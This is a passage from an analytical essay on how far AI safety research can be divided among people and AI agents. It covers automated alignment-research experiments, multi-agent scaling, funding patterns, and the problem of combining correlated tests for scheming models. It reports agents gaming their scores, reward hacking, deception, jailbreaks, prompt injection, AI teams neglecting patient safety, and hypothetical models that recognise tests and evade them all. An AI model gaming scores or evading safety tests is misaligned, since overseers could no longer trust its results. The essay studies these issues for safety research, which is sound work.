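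If a short proof from classical tools existed, mathematicians probably did not need a long series of new theories first. In the model of independent attempts, most of the delay was then m, the time until somebody has the right idea, rather than d, the time for the groundwork everyone needs first. More attempts reduce m only if they differ enough. Many experts had already tried this problem, so perhaps their training and favourite methods were too similar. However, a short proof is easier to recognise after someone has found it, and it can still depend on concepts that took generations to develop.

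Companies announce the problems that their systems solve but don't list all the problems they tried, so nobody can calculate from these successes how often AI fails or how long a typical hard problem now takes. Still, confident forecasts that hard problems will take decades have lost much of their support. Quanta Magazine mentions a report in which 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggest that universities might stop expecting job candidates to describe future research plans, because research is changing so quickly.

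### What a precise question provides

All of these problems had precise statements before any AI system worked on them. Sogge had stated the local smoothing conjecture 35 years earlier. Everybody agreed on what would count as a proof, and a computer could check one.

Even then, somebody had to check that the computer was verifying the right statement. Bolan and colleagues warn that a proof verified in Lean is meaningless if the theorem is stated wrongly. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore traced the formal statement back through its definitions and confirmed that it describes the original problem. That was possible because mathematicians agree on what a Hilbert space and a bounded operator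 are. A Lean statement about "goals" could contain no errors and still be unrelated to what people fear in an AI system.

The history of the invariant subspace problem also includes an accidental obfuscated argument. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found one of the counterexamples of the 1980s, posted a paper arguing that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had not accepted it when Claude's proof appeared. The proof implies that Enflo's argument contains an error but doesn't show where. Errors are often easier to find. When Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the same claim in 2013, readers found a gap within days. In conceptual alignment research, there may be neither a gap that everyone recognises nor a separate theorem that settles whether an argument is correct.

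AI could still help with definitions if researchers can turn part of the choice into mathematics. In 1948 Claude Shannon listed a few properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and proved that only one formula, up to a choice of units, satisfies them. Someone working on goals could require that doubling all the payoffs leave the score unchanged, then ask an AI system to find every formula that qualifies or prove that none does. This might have saved the researcher in the earlier example most of Wednesday, but she would still have had to decide whether a mouse that always runs away from cheese should score 0.69 or −0.69, because both choices meet the requirement.

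An AI system could also work out the consequences of a proposed definition in hours, so researchers would learn sooner if any were absurd. That would shorten each step of agent foundations research without dividing the step among workers. But the results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 answer existing questions in mathematics, computer science and physics, and none is a new account of what an agent or a goal is.

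People also have to understand a result before they can use it to choose the next question. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's proofs "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*, summarises an article by Jordana Cepelewicz predicting that mathematicians will spend more of their time interpreting such proofs. The simplified proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros suggest that interpretation need not take long. A proof settles a mathematical question even if nobody understands it, but a definition of a goal would be of little use if people could not understand it well enough to judge whether it captures what they mean.

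## Whether divided empirical work adds up

Empirical alignment research seems to divide without loss whenever a computer can grade every attempt, since someone then only has to pick the one with the best grade. Researchers at Anthropic applied this idea twice in 2026.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem that people may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. A small model labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and a larger model is trained on those labels. The aim is for the larger model to outperform the small one by drawing on abilities it already has.

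The score is again performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student as good as one trained on correct labels. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0.

Here the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and access to a server that scored its results, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. Within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

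One of their simple methods, which scored 0.75, was based partly on how the large model groups similar examples internally. If the teacher had given an example a different label from its neighbours, the label was more likely to be wrong. The method used this and a few other signals to choose the better half of the examples, and trained the student only on those.

The result is strong evidence that AI agents can do this kind of research, but weaker evidence about whether it can be divided among them. The experiment compared nine agents with two people, not with one agent working nine times as long. The agents' work was also closer to independent attempts than to divided labor, because each agent attempted the whole problem, though it could build on what the others had found.

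### Why different starting points helped, and then did not

Trammell suspected that a hundred Einsteins would be less useful than one Einstein and one Bohr, and Wen and colleagues tested a similar idea. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example gets. A second team of nine agents chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team made much less progress than the first, though it still almost tripled the human score.

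Copies of one model tend to propose the same ideas, so extra copies explore little that is new unless somebody assigns them different directions. More detailed instructions made results worse. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list again leaned towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. A fixed workflow also made results worse, whereas agents that were free to choose their own steps ran a small test first and used the result to decide what to do next. Each agent therefore worked through a chain of dependent steps, and the team gained by running nine different chains in parallel.

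Different starting points did not help in the August 2026 follow-up, the project that supplied the jailbreak scenario for the testers' week. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe how teams of five agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

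For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team seven times each. One kind started without a human idea, another with one expert's idea that all five agents shared, and the third with five different experts' ideas. All three did about equally well. The teams with five experts' ideas began with more variety, equivalent to nearly four equally popular types of method, compared with nearly three for the teams that shared an idea. This difference disappeared within about twenty methods, and in the second half of the runs every kind of team worked almost entirely on one type of method.

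The April comparison involved only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The problems also differed. The August agents all began with the same survey of published research, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods followed the same basic approach from an earlier paper. Using the same approach does little harm if the literature already contains a good one. In April the published methods had recovered only 23% of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

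### Do the gains carry over?

The agents had found their methods on chat data, and Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and computer code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the large model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

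Wen and colleagues also applied a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method uses the untrained student's preferences between answers to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too simple. The result shows that a method can do well on a small problem and bring no clear gain on a large one, but because they tested only one method, it doesn't show that the others would fail too.

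The August results generalized better. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In both Anthropic studies, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the cases they found.

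Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore come from fast feedback rather than better ideas.

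The study's score was designed to stop agents from solving only part of a problem. For each failure, agents had to improve results on three to five tests together, and their score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

One way to divide the work is to make each team responsible for one test. Chen and colleagues tried this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The team's method closed 71% of the gap on its own test, but of two other tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. They repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Every team raised its score on its own test, but the winning methods made almost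 no difference, on average, to scores on tests the teams had not worked on. Even if each team finds a method that passes its own test, finding one method that passes all three is a separate piece of work.

Divided work can add up when somebody scores the combined result. In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week improving larger models on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. In the first run, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten, so the separate goals were largely compatible. The conflict was with answering harmless requests, which was not one of the ten goals. A team responsible only for safety scores would have chosen the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48 points, against 22 for the best acceptable one, but refused too many harmless requests.

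Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than fifty attempts, the early version scored 65% on their measure of alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. This goes well beyond the April result on a production model, although the early version had already received some alignment training. The measure covers only the ten failures, and nobody has tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

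### Where extra agents stop helping

In the second week-long run, the agents made their best submission on the third day, then made another 112 over the next 80 hours without beating it. In the main experiments, teams typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

Later improvements in the score may also matter less. When Chen and colleagues audited a few methods in open-ended conversations, a mid-ranked method for reducing deception did as well as the top-ranked one. For prompt injection, reaching the middle of the ranking brought 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. They audited only four methods for each kind of failure, so this is only a hint that later gains improve the score more than they improve the model.

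These runs show what happens when a team works for longer, not when it gets bigger. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget of text for thinking and communicating as the single agent.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% for a single agent to 63%, an improvement of 81%. One agent could study the news while others read company filings and examined operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. In a team, one agent researched the recipe,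 another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, and the discussion used up text that the team could have used for the task.

The average effect across all tasks and team types was close to zero. Teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents on software repairs, which can be divided into parts and resemble much of what alignment experimenters do. Kim and colleagues attribute this to single agents already solving about half of these tasks, which left teams less room to improve.

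Under Amdahl's law, extra workers on a sequential task would be useless but not harmful. The harm comes from communication, as in Brooks's account of late software projects. In these experiments, the number of turns a team took grew roughly as the 1.7th power of its size, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that efficiency does not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that more structured coordination reduces the overhead.

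Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, so they measured how well agents divide a given amount of thinking, not how much sooner a team finishes when each new member adds computing power. A laboratory that can pay for the extra computing power would get better results than these. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of an earlier version of their full paper, Kim and Liu (2026) report a widely noticed figure that agents working without communicating amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. In the full paper, these numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

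### When nobody tests the whole system

A team can also produce sound parts and neglect the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did everything, and sometimes a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different programmer agent.

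The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated only those 27 and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

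Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, a team missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than a single agent did, a difference of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for two others.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to search the agents' records for an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they discovered it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. Teams also did worse on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, but the same behaviours explained less of the difference.

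Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. For the testers, this would mean appointing someone on Monday to be responsible for drawing the conclusions on Friday.

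These were software projects rather than alignment research, and all the agents were Claude models. The two goals conflicted, so a team's program was worse in one respect but cheaper to run. Still, a single agent with the same instructions made a different choice, so dividing the work changed the outcome in a way nobody had asked for.

### Combining results into one judgement

Somebody could at least have run the finished sepsis program. For the most serious alignment failures there may be no equivalent test, since it would mean releasing a model that might be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues build their argument about automated alignment research on this difficulty:

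1. Before releasing a new model, its developers need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely it is that the model is scheming.
2. They cannot measure scheming directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of the model's internal activity.
3. Each result leaves some doubt, and the doubts are related. The results may come from copies of one AI model, from reviewers with the same biases or from studies that make the same assumptions.
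4. To combine the results, somebody has to judge how closely the doubts are related.
5. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and one that people are often bad at.

Every result can therefore be correct while the overall assessment is badly wrong. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment research, developers might release a dangerous model before anyone noticed it.

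The first four steps are hard to dispute, but a critic could object to the last, since forecasters and safety engineers combine related evidence all the time. Bowkis and colleagues agree that alignment researchers could borrow their methods, for example by drawing a network of how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. But forecasters eventually learn what happened and engineers can study past accidents, while developers of a new kind of AI system have few such records.

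If one person ran every experiment, the experiments would probably share even more assumptions than they do when the work is divided. Dividing the work among people with different methods can help, but dividing it among copies of one model may not, as the 98% agreement on sycophancy suggests. If the approach they agreed on has a flaw that the benchmarks don't reveal, more than two hundred proposed methods have the same flaw. Automation also produces more results, and even checking every pair of them for a shared weakness would not be enough.

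Suppose three tests each miss half of all dangerous models. For any dangerous model, either all three tests miss it or exactly one does, with the four possibilities equally likely. Any two tests then both miss a quarter of the models, as they would if their errors were independent. But all three together also miss a quarter, which is twice the eighth expected if all three were independent, and comparing the tests in pairs would not reveal this.

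### Ten tests and one blind spot

Suppose developers run ten tests on a new model, and each test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss a dangerous model is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten tests share one blind spot and so miss the same models, the chance is 30%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one in twenty dangerous models has a trait that lets it pass every test, perhaps an ability to recognise when it is being tested. The tests miss the other dangerous models independently of one another, and each test still misses 30% of all dangerous models. The last column below assumes that the developers initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 10% and that a safe model always passes.

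| How the misses are related | Chance that ten tests all miss a dangerous model | Chance that a hundred tests all miss it | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0006% | Practically zero | Less than one in a million |
| One dangerous model in twenty evades every test | 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| One blind spot shared by all tests | 30% | 30% | 3.2% |

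A rare shared weakness makes a joint miss more than 8,000 times as likely as it would be if the tests were independent. Running ninety more tests of the same kind would not help. Adding one test that is unaffected by the hidden trait, and that also misses 30% of dangerous models, would cut the chance of a joint miss from 5% to 1.5%. If the developers don't know how the misses are related, they can only be sure that the chance that all ten tests miss a dangerous model is at most 30%, the same limit they had after the first test.

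If researchers had a hundred dangerous models to test, about five would pass every test, and the researchers would soon notice the problem. Instead, they have models that were made flawed on purpose, and these may lack the trait that matters. The relations between tests can also change from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would invalidate at once all the earlier results that assumed this was impossible.

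Methods such as debate don't yet solve the problem of combining divided empirical work, because they usually combine logical steps, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Researchers could judge each probability well and still not know how to combine them.

The developers could rely on fewer results, so that they have fewer relations to understand. But if an AI agent picks the most important papers out of thousands, they have to trust a choice that is also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and its accuracy would be the score. People could then read the few new studies closely. But the score would measure agreement with the original research, so a mistake that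 ran through all of that research could survive in the new studies.

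## Whether funders favour work that divides easily

Funders can buy tests of a model much more easily than a good definition of a goal, so it would not be surprising if they spent most of their money on tests. That alone would not show that they are biased towards research that divides easily.

Funding data would show a bias towards divisible research only if that research got a larger share of the money than the quality, cost and number of proposals could explain. Suppose a funder receives 80 proposals for experiments, at $1 million each, and 20 for theory, at $200,000 each. If it accepts a quarter of each kind, it spends $20 million on experiments and $1 million on theory. Experiments get about 95% of the money even though both kinds of proposal had the same chance of being funded.

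One would also have to show that divisibility itself attracts the extra money. Evaluations divide easily, but they are also fairly easy to check, and developers need them before releasing each new model. A cleaner test would compare funders' preferences between fifty experiments that can run in parallel and fifty that must run in sequence, with both sets equally easy to check and equally urgent. The available counts sort grants by subject, so they provide only indirect evidence.

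### Evaluations took most of the money in 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) is based on a few hours' review, in October 2024, of the grant database of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety. By its count, the foundation had made $28 million of technical safety grants so far that year, and 68% of the money, about $19 million, had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for all other technical work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

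The count is rough. Its author sorted most grants by name alone and warned that some were certainly in the wrong category. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so one decision produced much of the result. The projection is also fragile. Grants outside evaluations came to about $9 million by October, and the author seems to have assumed the same rate for the rest of the year. One $10 million grant in December would have nearly doubled the total.

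Even if every grant is in the right category, the figures don't show money moving from serial to divisible research. The other grants paid for things such as interpretability, robustness, forecasting and training new researchers, and much of this can also be divided. The author complained that most of the money went to measuring danger or building up the field, and very little to making AI systems safe.

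### Which topics Open Philanthropy preferred in 2025

A few months later, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It marked the foundation's favourite topics with a star and those for which it would "have a high bar" with a dagger. Three of the areas are mainly theoretical or conceptual: why trained models generalize as they do, clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

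| Kind of area | Number | Favourites | No mark | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly theoretical or conceptual | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mainly empirical | 18 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

One of the eight favourites is a borderline case because it needs theory as well as experiments. It uses knowledge of a model's internal structure to estimate how often the model will do something too rare to observe by sampling. Moving it to the first row would still leave 17 of the 21 areas mainly empirical.

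This is clearly a preference for empirical research, but less clearly one for divisible research. Benchmarks for interpretability methods and surveys of which rules models are willing to break are about as easy to divide as anything in alignment, and neither got a star. The only empirical topic with a dagger was designing language models that are easier to understand, which would mean building a new model from scratch. The three topics with daggers all look like long shots, which may explain the high bar better than the number of people who could work on them at once.

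Open Philanthropy also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and was not ranked by importance. In the same document, it argued that making superintelligence safe would probably take fundamental research towards a better theory of how AI systems behave, and warned that such research often takes years or even decades to become usable. The foundation therefore accepted much of the case for theory, but still told applicants who had a choice to avoid two of the three areas where they might have pursued it.

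Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its public grant lists for that year include 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, and outside estimates put its 2026 AI safety giving at around $1 billion. These totals cover policy and training as well as technical research, so they can't be compared with the $28 million from 2024, and they don't show how much went to theory.

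### The largest grant went to theorists

The best evidence against a bias toward work that divides easily is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. Redwood Research, an empirical safety group, runs on a $36 million grant from the same funder (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026).

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving probably would not have moved so fast if it had a settled dislike of theory.

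UK AISI's Alignment Project is smaller but broader. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million. UK AISI assessed more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model the training produces. But the reviewers judged applications partly on feasibility and "actionability", which may count against researchers who cannot yet say what they will do next year.

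OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. It said that progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself, so somebody should be doing research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It wanted this outside work to be "uncorrelated" with its own, so that the two would not share the same weaknesses. But we can infer little from the grant about OpenAI's own alignment research, much of which, the company says, goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models.

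Until 2026, funders had few places to send a large grant for theory. When Resolution launched in June, its founders wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. They also thought that safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, though they were recruiting for an alternative at the time. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists many people under the routine adjustment of models, which fits their description. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, equal to 7% to 13% of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

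### Theory that AI agents can share out

The grant to Resolution is good evidence that funders will pay for theory but much weaker evidence that they will pay for serial work. Resolution's founders expected checking ideas against both proofs and experiments to let people run more lines of automated research in parallel.

In an early project, for example, Resolution translated a deep theorem of geometry, the resolution of singularities, into Lean (Clark 2026, *Import AI 478*). Very roughly, the theorem lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. Resolution hopes to use it to study how the geometry of a training problem affects what a model learns.

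A researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that divided the task into small steps, closely following published proofs. A coordinating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which did mathematics, wrote Lean or checked that the work was on course. They produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000. This was possible because mathematicians had proved the theorem long ago and agreed on what it says. The researcher who spent a week defining a goal had no such plan to divide among other workers.

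RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is closer to her kind of work. It is a nonprofit, with cryptographers among its founders, that aims to define safety goals precisely, design mechanisms that meet them, and find out which goals are impossible. The founders expect definitions and mechanisms to develop together, because a new mechanism may reveal the right concept, and people may have to restate the problem after an impossibility proof. If they do develop together, many steps will depend on earlier ones. An institute like this could become a good test of whether funders will support serial work on a large scale.

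### Easy problems keep their researchers

Funding can concentrate on one kind of research even if no funder prefers it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like the drunk in the joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth imagines two beginners. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on AI governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate and gets some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, though their effect on AI safety is hard to measure.

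Small differences of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a hundred people start on hard problems and a hundred on easy ones. Every six months, half of those on hard problems have made enough progress to continue, compared with 90% of those on easy ones. After two years, about six people are left on the hard problems and 66 on the easy ones, so 91% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. The rates are invented, but they show how a funder who starts with an even split and asks only for some sign of progress could end up funding mostly easy problems.

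Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third beginner, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with its sensors so that nobody would detect the problem. She wonders whether it is possible to manage without trustworthy sensors, but she can't see how to begin and within seconds returns to an easier version of the question. He thinks she will then find reasons why the easier version is useful, and that her friends will agree.

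His examples are better explained by how easy the work is than by how easily it divides. Debate, Bob's subject, was slow and hard to divide even for a strong team at Google DeepMind. The Alignment Research Center received 197 separate proposals in two months for ELK, the subject Alice gave up. Bob stays in the field because he has something to show for his work, regardless of how many colleagues could have helped him.

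Wentworth also assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and refers to other essays for the argument. He concedes that under his selection model the easy problems might happen to be the right ones. A later reviewer of the essay developed this point, arguing that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritizing, since people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people entering the field. Another reviewer found the story of Carol insightful but doubted that researchers need to attack the central problem directly, arguing that those with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

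### Research that improves products

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, has a different explanation for the growth of empirical research. In *What just happened?* (2026), he attributes it to the companies that build AI and to the arguments for working there that safety researchers accepted. In the 2010s Christiano proposed studying how to align AI built with existing methods, instead of waiting for new ideas about intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano was right about how AI would develop, but that his proposal became an excuse for almost any engineering work.

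Ngo gives the example of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. When he joined OpenAI in 2021, a colleague was presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the work. According to Ngo, ChatGPT grew directly out of WebGPT, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. He suspects that people were drawn to projects like this partly because important projects bring money, prestige and closeness to power.

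If Ngo is right, companies fund safety research that also improves their products. That would tilt the field towards experiments, but it isn't a preference for work that divides easily, because a company would be just as willing to fund a long chain of dependent experiments that produced a better model. His evidence is a history of decisions at three companies, drawn partly from his own memory, and it includes guesses about motives. It doesn't compare what the companies spent on different kinds of alignment research.

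Critics have questioned whether events could have gone differently. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) points out that scientists rarely abandon a framework before experiments count against it. Theorists had warned for years that AI systems would pursue unintended goals, but the strongest evidence came from experiments on large language models, mostly after 2024. On this view, researchers who wanted to convince anyone had good reason to run experiments. The reply also suggests that too few people shared the theorists' outlook to change what the companies did, probably even if they spoke up bravely.

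Others doubt that the neglected theory was worth much more money. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective, who had contributed an early result to agent foundations, enjoyed the subject but saw little connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Another thought that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that physics must have looked the same before Newton. Neither side can prove its case yet, but funders who agree with the sceptics will give agent foundations little money because they judge its expected value to be low, whether or not the work can be divided.

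### Too few grantmakers and too few proposals

Some months before the 2025 call, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gave a much more ordinary reason for its low spending on technical safety. He said in a comment that the foundation had too few people to assess grants, partly because it had trouble hiring technical staff. When it checked what it was missing, it was also "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

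A shortage of staff could lead funders to favour evaluations unintentionally. After a call for benchmarks, two or three people can judge dozens of similar proposals by the same criteria. Conceptual proposals, such as one to redefine agency, differ more from one another, and someone has to follow the reasoning of each to judge it. If a grantmaker needs ten hours to assess a $1 million benchmark and sixty hours to assess a $200,000 conceptual project, an hour spent assessing benchmarks allocates thirty times as much money. Benchmarks have the advantage here because they are easy to assess, and work that is easy to assess is often easy to divide.

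Events since then fit Favaloro's account fairly well. Coefficient Giving now has around seventy people working on AI safety, and it approved the Resolution grant in six weeks. But AI systems had also become much better at mathematics by then, and Resolution's founders gave this as a reason to fund theory on a large scale. The grant may therefore reflect a better opportunity as much as a larger staff.

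The shortage of people to fund has lasted longer. Ngo thinks the field lacks talent more than money, and that funders struggle to tell in advance who will do good research. He also blames the funders, and sees the biggest one as constrained by ideology and politics. Resolution found too few experienced researchers available to found new teams. It admitted that it might make this worse by hiring the same people, and it has no plans to train beginners. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* was inviting people to start new AI safety projects because it saw important problems "that no one owns". Funders would have less need to look for founders if they already had many excellent proposals.

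Some of the institutions that might have sent in theoretical proposals had also closed or changed direction. MIRI turned to public communication and policy in 2024 because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, closed that year after the university faculty it belonged to stopped it from hiring and raising money. Neither ended its research because it lacked a willing donor. Experimenters were affected too. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which did mostly experiments.

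### How much money a project can use

The common claim that experiments cost more than theory is becoming less reliable. The usual reason given is that experiments need computing power, while a theorist needs only a salary, and the 2025 call did offer to pay for access to commercial models, rented computers and data from human participants. But the work of Anthropic's nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, while Resolution's week of formal mathematics cost more than seven times as much.

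The number of people who can usefully join a project probably matters more, and through it divisibility directly affects how much funding the work receives. Suppose only three researchers have a promising approach to defining goals, and each costs $200,000 a year. A funder with $1 million can support all three and spend the remaining $400,000 on evaluations. If its budget grows to $20 million and no fourth researcher appears, it can still spend only $600,000 on defining goals. That work's share of the budget falls from 60% to 3%, even though the funder has accepted every good proposal and may think the work more important than evaluations.

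Budgets may well grow this fast. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Even a small part of that would be far more than the few known specialists in serial problems could spend. The share of money going to divisible research would then rise almost automatically, so the rise would be poor evidence that funders are biased towards it.

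If capable people with serial projects were applying for money and getting none, that would be stronger evidence that funders favour work that divides easily. UK AISI turned down more than 740 applications to the Alignment Project. Some may have been from such people, but the announcement gives only the total.

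## Whether automation plans favour work that divides easily

The supply of researchers limits how much funders can spend on hard alignment problems. AI agents could remove that limit, and the leading AI companies all plan to have agents do a large part of alignment research. Their plans differ in what the agents would do first.

Jan Leike set out the basic idea in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He thought the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If AI systems could do the work, organisations could make more progress on alignment by buying more computing power. He proposed building a "minimal viable product", start-up jargon for the simplest useful version of a product. He meant an AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help people align a more capable one. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have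 access to the open internet.

Leike expected machines to help both by working faster than people and by trying more things in parallel. Writing code was the obvious place to start, but he also hoped machines would come up with ideas. He argued that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so he wondered how good the best of a hundred or a million alignment ideas from a future model would be.

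The value of generating many ideas depends on how accurately reviewers judge them. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good. A hundred ideas will probably include no good ones, while a million should include about a hundred. If reviewers recognise every good idea but wrongly approve one bad idea in a thousand, they will also approve about a thousand bad ideas, so only one approved idea in eleven will be good. A proof checker almost never makes this mistake, but reviewers judging definitions of a goal would probably make it more than once per thousand bad ideas, since experts still disagree about existing definitions.

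Leike saw that a system like this might speed up AI capabilities more than alignment, because daily empirical alignment research is much like other machine learning work. He thought companies would automate machine learning research anyway, so building the alignment version might not change the overall pace.

### The Superalignment team

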